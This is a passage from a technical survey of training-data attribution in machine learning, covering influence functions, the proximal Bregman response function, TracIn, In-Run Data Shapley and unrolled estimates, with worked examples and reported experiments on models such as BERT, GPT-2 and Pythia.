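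They then defined a quantity that differs from the formula only by the last two errors, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the final weights, converged or not, and $f(\theta, x)$ the model's output. The PBRF is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),\, f(\theta^s,x_j)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

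The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training inputs, the second rewards a higher loss on example $i$, and the third penalises movement of the weights. The PBRF therefore gives weights that make the model worse at one example while keeping its outputs and weights close to their current values. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing the example.

The distance $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_j(y)$ is the loss on example $j$ as a function of the output $y$, and $y^s$ is the final model's output, then

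$$D_j(y, y^s) = \ell_j(y) - \ell_j(y^s) - \nabla \ell_j(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current output. For a squared-error loss $\tfrac12(y - t)^2$ with target $t$, it is $\tfrac12(y - y^s)^2$, which is the same loss with the model's current output $y^s$ in place of the target. The final weights are therefore optimal at $\epsilon = 0$ even if training stopped early.

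The definition also explains why the Gauss-Newton Hessian appears. At $\theta^s$ the slope of $D_j$ with respect to the output is zero, so the term containing the network's own curvature vanishes, leaving exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes this point when it describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact for a tiny change in the example's weight, but using it for a full removal still involves linearization error.

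Bae and colleagues compared the formula's predictions of test loss with three kinds of actual result, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
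| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removed examples, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero, so most of the correlations in the first two columns could be noise. Agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, although the rank correlations are lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet).

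These results show that the formula approximates the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is the quantity people wanted to measure. Wei and colleagues object that its training objective is non-standard and that Bae and colleagues chose it to be close to influence functions. Ordinary further training is closer to the definition of sensitivity, and the formula agreed only weakly with it, though Bae and colleagues did not average over data orders. The PBRF has still become a common answer to the broken assumptions, for instance in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Bae and colleagues also argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need an exact match with retraining.

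### Predictions fade as training continues

Even for further training, a score computed at one set of weights is accurate for only a limited number of steps. Two training runs that differ slightly at one step have slightly different gradients at the next, and the difference between the runs can grow. If it grew by 1% per step, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

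Schioppa and colleagues prove this kind of exponential upper bound on the distance between the weights of two runs. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates over the steps, so many small steps count as much as a few large ones. To test whether real networks come close to the bound, they continued training BERT on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and an image network on CIFAR-10, with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the data in the same order. The distance between the weights grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

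They then tested the scores. For each of 32 training examples, they started from a checkpoint, reduced that example's weight, and recorded the change in loss on 16 test inputs after every step. They correlated these changes with scores computed at the starting checkpoint and repeated the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For the image network, it was never as high and declined steadily.

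Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch, because these functions can only predict the effect of a limited amount of further training. They used this limited prediction to correct model errors. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer for the test input, and trained for at most 50 steps. On SST-2 this corrected far more errors than doing the same with random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. The method only requires that the current model respond strongly to the chosen examples, so it does not depend on knowing where the error came from.

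### Further training as the standard

Wei and colleagues judge final-checkpoint methods by how well they estimate the sensitivity $S_i$ defined earlier. They show that gradient similarity and influence functions approximate $S_i$ if the further training is short.

For a short stretch of training, the weights move only a small distance $\Delta$ from the final weights, so we can replace the loss by its slope and curvature there. The change from further training on all the data is then roughly the $\Delta$ that minimises

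$$\nabla R^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where the last term keeps the movement small. Removing example $i$ subtracts $\frac1n L(z_i)$ from the loss.

**First order.** Without the curvature term, the minimum is at $\Delta = -\nabla R/\lambda$, which is one gradient step with learning rate $1/\lambda$. Without example $i$, it is at $-(\nabla R - \frac1n \nabla L(z_i))/\lambda$. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\nabla R$, and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives

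$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\, \nabla\phi^\top \nabla L(z_i)$$

which is gradient similarity times a constant.

**Second order.** Keeping the curvature and applying the same kind of derivation as for the influence function gives

$$S_i \approx \frac1n\, \nabla\phi^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} \big(\nabla L(z_i) + \nabla^2 L(z_i)\, \Delta_D\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Delta_D$ is the change from further training on all the data. If the final weights have converged, $\Delta_D$ is zero and we have the damped influence function. If they haven't, the extra term adjusts for how the example's gradient changes as the model keeps training. Existing methods ignore this term.

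Neither derivation assumes that the loss is convex or that training has converged, so influence functions are better justified as estimates of the effects of brief further training than of the effects of retraining.

The second formula also links damping to the length of further training, with larger damping corresponding to a shorter stretch. For a simple quadratic loss, $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ have roughly the same effect as damping of $1/(\eta t)$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the matrix $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the influence function turns into gradient similarity.

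### How closely the scores match further training

Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets. Four were tabular datasets covering concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit risk (FICO) and personal income (Folktables), and each was used with a network of two hidden layers. The other two were CIFAR-10, used with the image network ResNet-9, and SST-2, used with BERT. They removed 100 training examples, one at a time, from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the others, and repeated every removal with 100 random data orders. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU hours.

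To remove an example, they subtracted $\frac1n$ times its loss from the loss on every batch, so the removal did not depend on when the example would have come up. In the main results, they subtracted the average outcome over all the removals from each outcome, because subtracting the outcome of further training on all the data left a shifting bias on some datasets. The resulting scores therefore measure how sensitive the model is to one example compared with the other removed examples.

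For each test input, they computed the cosine similarity between a method's scores and the further-training scores. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

On the tabular data, gradient similarity at first scored among the highest of all the methods, then declined with further training. The rate of decline varied between datasets, perhaps because some models were further from convergence than others. Influence functions with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, computed with LiSSA or a similar iterative method, held steady or improved, but never reached gradient similarity's early peak. LiSSA with the true Hessian did consistently worse. EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and equally well or better on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2. DataInf, another influence-function method, gave almost the same scores as gradient similarity.

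The scores from the iterative influence-function methods also peaked and declined on the concrete and energy data when Wei and colleagues used a different optimizer for the further training. The choice of damping may also have lowered these methods' scores. Similarity rose as damping increased, and the value used, 0.01, was not fully tuned. Since very large damping reduces influence functions to gradient similarity, some of the gap between the two kinds of method may come from this setting.

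Averaging over more data orders brought the further-training results closer to the scores, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders. Averaging may also explain why influence functions were more accurate here than in Schioppa and colleagues' BERT experiment, which compared single pairs of runs. A formula based on slope and curvature can't predict how small differences grow in one run, but much of that variation cancels in an average.

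On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the scores from all methods agreed much less with the results of further training, and Wei and colleagues concede that the two are "perhaps not at all" similar. On SST-2, nearly all the true sensitivities were close to zero, with only one or two large values at either end. These large values almost always belonged to the same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", whatever the test sentence. A researcher who read the top scores as an explanation of one prediction would have missed that these phrases affected nearly every prediction.

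A score that uses only the final weights therefore excludes most information about the training run, but it isn't necessarily model-faithful, because it can still be a bad estimate of how the final model responds. The evidence that these scores measure contribution is even weaker. On the concrete and energy data, gradient similarity matched the results of short further training well, but none of the gradient-based scores correlated much with leave-one-out retraining. Noise in the retraining results could partly explain the low correlation.

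### Examples that the model already fits

Critics often object that these methods overlook what the model has learned best. In logistic regression, the gradient for a training example is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. An example with a probability of 0.99 therefore has a gradient one fiftieth the size of that of an otherwise identical example with a probability of 0.5. If a language model predicts a document almost perfectly, the document's gradient is close to zero, and so is its score, even if the model learned a fact from that document alone. The highest-scoring examples tend to be those the model still fits badly, such as mislabelled or ambiguous ones.

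A score near zero can be a badly wrong estimate of an example's contribution, as it is for the fully fitted examples in the two-weight model. It is usually an accurate estimate of sensitivity, because if the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, taking or omitting another training step on it makes almost no difference.

High scores for badly fitted examples are also useful. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish, then made an invisible change to one training picture. The picture contained both animals, and the model had been less confident about it than about any other training picture. After retraining, the model got 16 of 30 targeted test pictures wrong. Wei and colleagues also flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they were testing and tried to find them by actually training the model further. On SST-2, the measured sensitivities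 separated flipped from correct labels with a score of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were lower on the credit data (0.758) and the income data (0.627).

The defence of near-zero scores works only if the further training is short. A model can forget an example once it stops training on it, and the difference between further training with and without the example then grows, even if the model fitted the example well at first. In the two-weight model with a small penalty on the weights, the influence function for A matches the sensitivity after one step but falls far short of it after a hundred. Wei and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing how long to train. If the further training is too short, the effect of an example may be too small to measure, and if it is too long, the result may no longer describe the original model.

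## Methods that add up influence across checkpoints

You can't tell from the final weights of the two-weight model where training started, but you can from checkpoints saved during training. Multi-checkpoint methods compute a score at several points of one training run and add up the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known one, TracIn. TracIn scores reflect the history of a run, which final-checkpoint methods miss, but these scores are still not contributions.

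### TracIn

Suppose each training step uses a single example. The ideal version of TracIn credits each example with the fall in test loss at the steps that used it. If $T_i$ is the set of steps that used example $z_i$, its score for test input $z$ is

$$\text{Ideal}_i = \sum_{t \in T_i} \big[L(z;\theta_t) - L(z;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

A positive score means the example lowered the test loss. Each training step uses exactly one example, so the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in test loss over the run.

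We can apply this to the two-weight model, using the run from $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 1 and giving the test input $(1, 1)$ a target of 4. The measurement is now the loss, $\tfrac12(\text{prediction} - 4)^2$. The step on A raises the prediction from 0 to 2, so the loss falls from 8 to 2 and A scores 6. The step on B raises the prediction to 3, so the loss falls to 0.5 and B scores 1.5.

The ideal version has a practical drawback, because someone has to choose the test inputs before training starts and evaluate them at every step. Garima and colleagues first replace the actual fall in loss with an estimate from the slope:

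$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{t \in T_i} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z;\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

Each term is the learning rate times the gradient similarity at that step's weights. At $(0, 0)$, the test gradient is $(-4, -4)$ and A's gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so A's score is 8. At $(2, 0)$, the test gradient is $(-2, -2)$ and B's gradient is $(0, -1)$, so B's score is 2.

Both scores are a third too high. The formula uses the loss's starting slope for the whole step, but the loss flattens as the prediction approaches 4. During the step on A, the slope with respect to the prediction goes from −4 to −2. The average slope of −3 over a movement of 2 gives the true fall of 6, whereas the formula uses −4 and gives 8. Halving the step size cuts A's overshoot from 2 to 0.5, because the error grows with the square of the step size.

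Garima and colleagues checked this approximation on a network with 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Across training steps and 100 test images, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. However, the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were too large by the same factor. In the two-weight model, the estimates of 8 and 2 correlate perfectly with the true values of 6 and 1.5, even though each estimate is a third too large.

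The ideal version assumes one example per batch, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Real training steps use batches of several examples, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the fall in loss from a step among the examples in its batch. The slope estimate avoids this problem because it is a sum with one term for each example, so each example receives its own term divided by the batch size.

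Even this version needs the weights at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only $K$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z;\theta_{t_k})^\top \nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_k})$$

The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example exactly once and keeps the learning rate constant. It also replaces the weights when each example is used with those of the next checkpoint.

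This last change affects what the score means, because the formula no longer depends on when or whether training used the example. Garima and colleagues also interpret TracInCP as estimating the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint, and they point out that it can then score examples outside the training data. Interpreted this way, TracInCP adds up the model's sensitivity at several past checkpoints, each estimated from slopes alone.

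They also suggest that ignoring the order of the data is in a sense an improvement, since another run would use a different order. Ignoring it helps when the question is about the learning algorithm, but hurts when the question is about one particular run.

### What the sum leaves out

When the measurement is the test loss, the sensitivity to both A and B is still 0. Retraining without A gives a prediction of 1 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5, so A's contribution is 4. Retraining without B raises the loss from 0.5 to 2, so B's contribution is 1.5. The ideal TracIn scores are 6 for A and 1.5 for B.

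The scores for A differ because removing A would change how much B lowers the loss. B lowers it by 1.5 after A's step but would lower it by 3.5 without A, so B would make up for 2 of the 6 units credited to A.

The order of training matters too. If B comes first, it lowers the loss from 8 to 4.5, and A then lowers it to 0.5. The ideal scores become 4 for A and 3.5 for B, although the final weights and both contributions are the same as before.

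Later updates can also erase or amplify an early effect. Suppose training uses a third example between A and B. A's score stays at 6 whatever the third example is, because the score depends only on A's own step. A's contribution can change a great deal:

- If the third example has input $(1, 0)$ and target 3, its step sets the first weight to 3 whether or not A came before. A's contribution is then 0.
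- If the third example has input $(2, 0)$ and target 4, the model already fits it after A, and the step changes nothing. Without A, the gradient is $(-8, 0)$ and the first weight jumps to 8. The run then ends at $(8, 1)$ with a prediction of 9 and a loss of 12.5, so A's contribution is 12, twice its score.

The later step multiplies A's effect on the first weight by 0 in the first case and by −3 in the second. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) includes such a factor for every later update, but TracIn's sum has none.

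TracIn therefore divides the change in loss between the start and end of training among the training examples, and is not meant to estimate what the final model would have been without one of them. Garima and colleagues argue that this suits data with near-duplicates better than leave-one-out, which may give none of the duplicates any credit. This is a good argument for using TracIn to share out credit, but not for treating its scores as predictions about retraining.

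### In-Run Data Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, divides the change in loss at each step among the batch and adds up the shares. For any subset $S$ of the batch $B_t$, it defines a utility, which is the fall in test loss if the step had used only the examples in $S$:

$$v_t(S) = L(z;\theta_t) - L\Big(z;\ \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{j \in S} \nabla L(z_j;\theta_t)\Big)$$

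A positive value here means a helpful example, as in TracIn, though Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign. Each example's share of the step is its Shapley value, which here is the extra fall in loss from adding the example to those already included, averaged over all possible orders of adding the examples.

Suppose A and B are in the same batch and training starts from $(0, 0)$. A alone would lower the loss by 6, B alone by 3.5, and both together by 7.5. A lowers the loss by 6 if it joins first and by 4 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 5. B lowers it by 3.5 if it joins first and by 1.5 if it joins second, so its share is 2.5.

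Trying every order is impossible for a large batch. Wang and colleagues instead approximate the loss by its slope, or by its slope and curvature, and derive an exact formula for the Shapley value of the approximation. The first-order version gives the same terms as TracIn's slope estimate at every step. The second-order version is

$$\sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \Big[\eta_t\, \nabla L(z;\theta_t)^\top g_i - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H_t^{(z)} \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j\Big]$$

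where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ at $\theta_t$ and $H_t^{(z)}$ is the Hessian of the test loss. For the batch containing A and B, the first-order scores are 8 and 4, and the second-order scores are 5 and 2.5. When A and B have separate steps, the second-order version turns TracIn's 8 and 2 into the true falls of 6 and 1.5. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic. On the language model GPT-2, the error in the estimated change in loss was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order one.

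The second term also reduces an example's score if the batch contains similar examples. If A and an exact copy share a batch and the step uses their average gradient, each scores 3. The term does not include copies in other batches, so if A and its copy are in separate steps, the first one still gets all the credit.

The scores depend on the weights and batches of a single training run, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the scores apply to one specific model rather than to an average.

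They also interpret the total utility, the sum of $v_t(S)$ over all steps, as the cumulative change in loss if training had used only the examples in $S$. But every step in this sum starts from weights that the full dataset produced. In the run on A and then B, the total utility of B alone is 1.5, the fall in loss from $(2, 0)$, which the weights reached only because of A. Training on B alone would lower the loss by 3.5. The total utility therefore divides up credit for the run that happened and does not measure the effect of training on a subset alone.

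### Attribution during pretraining

Computing a separate gradient for every example would badly slow the training of a large model. Wang and colleagues avoid this in the layers that hold most of the weights, where an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore the product of two much shorter dot products. If the test example is added to the batch, the ordinary gradient calculation produces everything needed for the first-order scores, so training runs almost as fast as usual. The second-order scores take about twice as long. Both methods require the test examples to be available before training.

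This made it possible to compute scores while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a collection of text from 16 domains, with the copyrighted parts removed. Wang and colleagues took a training passage about a band's new line-up and had GPT-4 write texts that were less and less like it. They then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their scores for each new text. For texts that shared only the topic, such as a story about a violinist discovering jazz, the original passage ranked 146th on average with the first-order method, 292nd with influence functions, and about 20,900th with BM25, which matches words.

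Wang and colleagues conclude that training data can contribute to text that does not resemble it, and that the data's owners should be compensated. The ranks show that the method finds related passages without relying on shared words. But the model might have done just as well on the violinist story without that passage, since many other passages about musicians could have taught it the same things.

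Wang and colleagues scored the passages in a subset of about 10 billion tokens, removed the roughly 16% with negative scores, and trained GPT-2 again on the rest. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, though slightly less. This is good evidence that the removed passages were harmful as a group, but it does not test the score of any single passage.

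### Scores under a different optimizer

These formulas assume that each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Most large networks train with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each weight's past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Under Adam, a weight with gradients of around 0.01 moves about as far in a step as a weight with gradients of around 1. The ordinary formulas would therefore understate the influence of an example that acts mainly on the first weight by a factor of about a hundred, relative to an example that acts mainly on the second.

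*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each example's gradient with the step that Adam would take on it, holding the running averages from earlier steps fixed. An approximation keeps training at about 95% of its normal speed. Because the averages are held fixed, the method leaves out the effect that an example's gradient has on later steps through them.

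How much the scores change depends on the comparison. Within one Adam run, the ordinary scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects of single Adam steps, and the new scores had one above 0.99. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.74 or 0.11 for the ordinary scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The scores were compared with the effects of single Adam steps rather than with retraining, so the result confirms that the formula describes each step correctly, but not that the sum measures contribution.

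Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on many subsets, once with Adam and once with ordinary steps. They found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets of values and concluded that an example's value depends on the optimizer. This is plausible, but noise from retraining could also produce a low correlation. Comparing two sets of values from the same optimizer with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

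When they used the methods to find the source of a paraphrased passage among about 1,000 candidates, the Adam version ranked it 7th on average and the ordinary version ranked it 150th. Wang and colleagues had also used the ordinary formula as a stand-in for Adam, and it ranked the source of a paraphrase first among 320,000 candidates. The two experiments used different models and data, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

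Removing data gave a smaller advantage. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model on 5,000 film-review sentences from SST-2, removed the 10% with the lowest Adam scores, and retrained. Accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing random sentences. With 30% removed, the gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points, or about seven of the 872 test sentences.

### Influence that changes sign during training

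Influence summed over a training run is harder to interpret when an example's effect changes during the run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this can happen. They trained a small network to list the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved the network's output for the sparrow in the first stage, because both are animals, but made it worse in the second, when the network had to learn how the two differ.

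To measure influence, Lee and colleagues sampled many sets of weights near each checkpoint and recorded whether the losses on two objects tended to rise and fall together. If so, giving one object more weight in training should reduce the loss on the other. They then retrained the network without one object, compared its losses with those of the original network throughout training, and found a similar pattern. They also removed objects for short periods only, and the effect was largest when the period coincided with the peak in measured influence.

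In Pythia, a family of open language models, influence also changed over training. Very early on, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon each made the other harder to predict. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text began to influence one another more about 128 steps into training. This influence peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell. These effects were estimated without retraining. Lee and colleagues, however, trained a smaller language model with extra weight on such patterns at different times. The extra weight sped up the formation of the mechanism that copies these patterns much more when they applied it as the mechanism was starting to form than when they applied it earlier.

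Lee and colleagues warn that opposite effects from different stages of training could cancel in methods such as TracIn. If the steps on the dog lower the loss on the sparrow by 0.5 early and raise it by 0.5 later, the dog's total score is 0, the same as for an object that never had an effect. Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal in GPT-2. For a test text about mathematics, the scores of general web pages were positive in the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero.

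Lee and colleagues allow that a sum whose terms cancel may still accurately measure cumulative impact. This is true of the dog's effect on the loss over the course of training, but not necessarily of its effect on the final model. The network also learns from other animals how to separate animals from plants, so the sparrow would probably have received most of the early help without the dog. The later harm might last or might also disappear. The dog's contribution to the final model could therefore be positive, negative or zero when the total is 0. Separate scores for each stage would at least show that the dog had an effect, and when.

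### Choosing the checkpoints

Checkpoints determine which of these stages enter the sum. In the two-weight model, a single checkpoint can give three different answers:

| Checkpoint | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step on A, $(0, 0)$ | 8 | 4 |
| Between the two steps, $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 2 |
| After the step on B, $(2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |

The full slope estimate takes A's score from the first row and B's from the second. TracInCP takes both from the next saved checkpoint, so if the only checkpoint is at the end of the run, both scores are 0. This case is extreme because one step is enough to fit each example. With small steps, the weights change less before the next checkpoint, but an example's gradient will still often be smaller after the model has trained on it.

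TracInCP with only the final checkpoint is gradient similarity at the final weights. Garima and colleagues warn that scores computed this way can be noisy. In their handwritten-digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full slope estimate than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially those from periods when the loss was falling fast. Garima and colleagues recommend taking more checkpoints from such periods, avoiding the very beginning, where the loss fluctuates, and not relying on checkpoints after convergence, where the gradients are tiny.

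They also changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tried to find the wrong ones by ranking the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The ranking from the 30th checkpoint had more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the one from the 150th had more trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Using only one of these checkpoints would give a distorted idea of how the errors were spread across classes.

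Wang and colleagues argue that TracInCP's results depend heavily on the chosen checkpoints and may differ greatly from the sum over all training steps. They add that using only the network's last layer, as Garima and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 to save computation, can bias the scores further. The loss of accuracy matters less for some tasks. On the handwritten digits, the version that used every training step found mislabelled images only slightly faster than the version that used every 30th checkpoint.

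## Methods that follow an example's effect to the end of training

TracIn measures how an example's own training steps changed the loss at the time, but later steps can erase or amplify that effect. Unrolling follows the effect through all the later steps to the final weights. It estimates the example's contribution, meaning how the final model would differ if the example had been left out of training. But unrolling requires a detailed record of training, and later methods differ mainly in how they reduce that requirement.

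### Deriving the unrolled estimate

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, except that one run leaves out example $z_i$. Suppose $z_i$ appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ examples. Let $\delta_t$ be the weights of the run without $z_i$ minus the weights of the run with it, just before step $t$.

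1. Up to step $k$ the runs are identical. At step $k$, the run without $z_i$ misses that example's share of the update, so $\delta_{k+1} = \frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k)$.
2. At each later step, both runs take a gradient step on the same batch from slightly different weights. Their gradients differ by about $H_t\,\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch.
3. The difference therefore becomes $\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\,\delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$.
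4. Repeating this up to the last step and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives

$$\phi(\theta_{\setminus i}) - \phi(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k)$$

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each later step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\sigma$. If $\eta\sigma$ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the difference is left after 50 steps. The difference stays the same in a flat direction and grows where the curvature is negative. If we replace every factor with the identity and take the gradient of the measurement at step $k$ instead of at the end, we get TracIn's term for that step.

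We can check the formula on the two-weight model, using the run from $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 1 and the prediction as the measurement. A's gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so the difference after its step is $(-2, 0)$. The loss on B curves only along the second weight, so the step on B multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0, which leaves $(-2, 0)$. The prediction's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the estimate for A is −2. B's gradient is $(0, -1)$ and no steps follow, so the estimate for B is −1. Both estimates match the contributions found by retraining.

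The formula also handles the third example that TracIn failed on, because it includes the factor of 0 or −3 by which that example's step multiplies A's effect. With the factor of −3, the difference becomes $(6, 0)$ and the estimated rise in the prediction is 6, which matches retraining.

These results are exact because the gradients and the prediction are linear in the weights. The loss is not linear in the weights, so the formula can fail when the measurement is the loss. With a target of 4, the gradient of the loss at the end of training is $(-1, -1)$. Using the factor of −3, the formula predicts that removing A lowers the loss by 6, but the loss actually rises by 12. The formula gets the weights right, but a linear approximation of the loss is inaccurate when the prediction moves from just below the target to far above it.

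### One backward pass for all examples

Following each training example forward separately would take about as much computation as retraining. Hara and colleagues instead multiply the factors from the end of training backward. They start with the gradient of the measurement at the final weights and carry this one vector back through training, updating it at each step by $u \leftarrow u - \eta_t H_t u$. They score each use of an example by taking the dot product of its gradient with the current vector, then multiplying by the learning rate and dividing by the batch size. One pass scores the whole training set for one measurement, using Hessian-vector products rather than the full Hessian.

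However, the pass needs the batch, the learning rate and the weights from every step. For a model with a billion four-byte weights, saving the weights from 100,000 steps would take about 400 terabytes. Hara and colleagues tested their estimates on logistic regression and a network of two eight-unit layers, with training sets of only 200 examples, so they could rerun training without each example. They report that the method accurately identified the influential examples.

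The approximation in step 2 also adds a small error at every training step. Hara and colleagues prove a limit on the total error for neural networks, but that limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* proves a limit that does not grow with the length of training. The proof assumes that curvature falls during training and that learning rates shrink fast enough for their sum to stay bounded. The weights can then move only a limited distance, however long training lasts, so the result gives little assurance that the error stays small in long runs with larger learning rates.

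### Leaving out one use of an example

Many language models see most of their pretraining text only once. For such data it makes sense to ask what would change if training had skipped an example at the step that used it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* calls the answer trajectory-specific leave-one-out:

$$\text{TSLOO}_i(k) = \phi(\theta_T \text{ without } z_i \text{ at step } k) - \phi(\theta_T)$$

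These methods vary one use of an example while keeping the starting weights, all the batches and every other use of the example the same. Two identical documents can therefore have different values if one came early in training and the other late, whereas an influence function computed at the final weights gives them the same score.

If training uses an example once, this quantity equals the example's run-specific contribution. If training uses it repeatedly, the two can differ, because one use can replace another, just as the exact copy of A replaced A. For instance, if the two-weight model trains on A, B, A and B again, skipping either use of A leaves the prediction unchanged, although removing A altogether lowers it by 2.

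The paper nevertheless estimates the effect of removing an example from all passes by adding up the estimates for each use. For a small digit-recognition network trained for three passes, these sums correlated strongly with the effects measured by rerunning training, as did the estimates for removing an example from the last pass only. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the measured effects. In this network, unlike in the two-weight model, one use of an example probably did not fully make up for the loss of another.

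For larger models, the paper stores each example's estimated effect on the final weights as a vector, which it calls a data value embedding. It approximates the Hessian by products of the training gradients. If $e_t(z)$ is the vector for an example $z$ used at step $t$, and the learning rate absorbs the batch size, then

$$e_k(z_i) \approx \eta_k\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k) - \eta_k\sum_{t>k}\sum_{z \in B_t}\big(\nabla L(z;\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k)\big)\,e_t(z)$$

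The first term is the example's own step. The second subtracts the effects of later examples, weighted by how similar their gradients are to its own. For example, an early text about quantum computing loses most of its effect if many texts on the subject follow, and keeps it if few do.

To score a test input, one takes the dot product of its gradient at the final weights with the stored vectors. One can therefore choose test inputs after training, which In-Run Data Shapley does not allow. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of the Pile, the compressed vectors took up 171 gigabytes. Producing them was about 16 times as fast as the equivalent step in an efficient influence-function program.

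### When in training examples matter most

The scores for Pythia-410M went through three phases. Examples from a very short period at the start of training had the highest influence on the final model. Influence then fell to a low level for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end.

The paper's explanation uses both terms of the formula above. Gradients start large and shrink quickly, so later training erases only part of the first examples' effect. In the middle of training, gradients are steadier, and an example's effect fades as similar examples follow it. Late examples have fewer examples after them, so their effects fade less. This fading differs from forgetting in the usual sense, where a model gets worse at old material after training on something else. The model may still perform well on the material, but its performance no longer depends on the earlier example.

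A test with GPT-2, trained for three passes over Wikipedia text, gave a similar result. The test input was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the first pass, a different passage, about the history of a war, scored highest. The matching passage ranked first only after the second and third passes, whereas a search for matching text would have ranked it first every time.

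The paper also checked the phases by training Pythia-410M on batches chosen for gradients that pointed in the same direction as the gradient on validation text. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit.

This is reasonable evidence that the start and end of training are good times to be selective about data, but it does not test the scores of individual examples. The phases also describe influence divided by the learning rate, so a late example can have a high score and still change the final model little if the learning rate is very small by then. The formula also assumes ordinary gradient steps, which the paper acknowledges are only a stand-in for Adam.

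### SOURCE: averages over stretches of training

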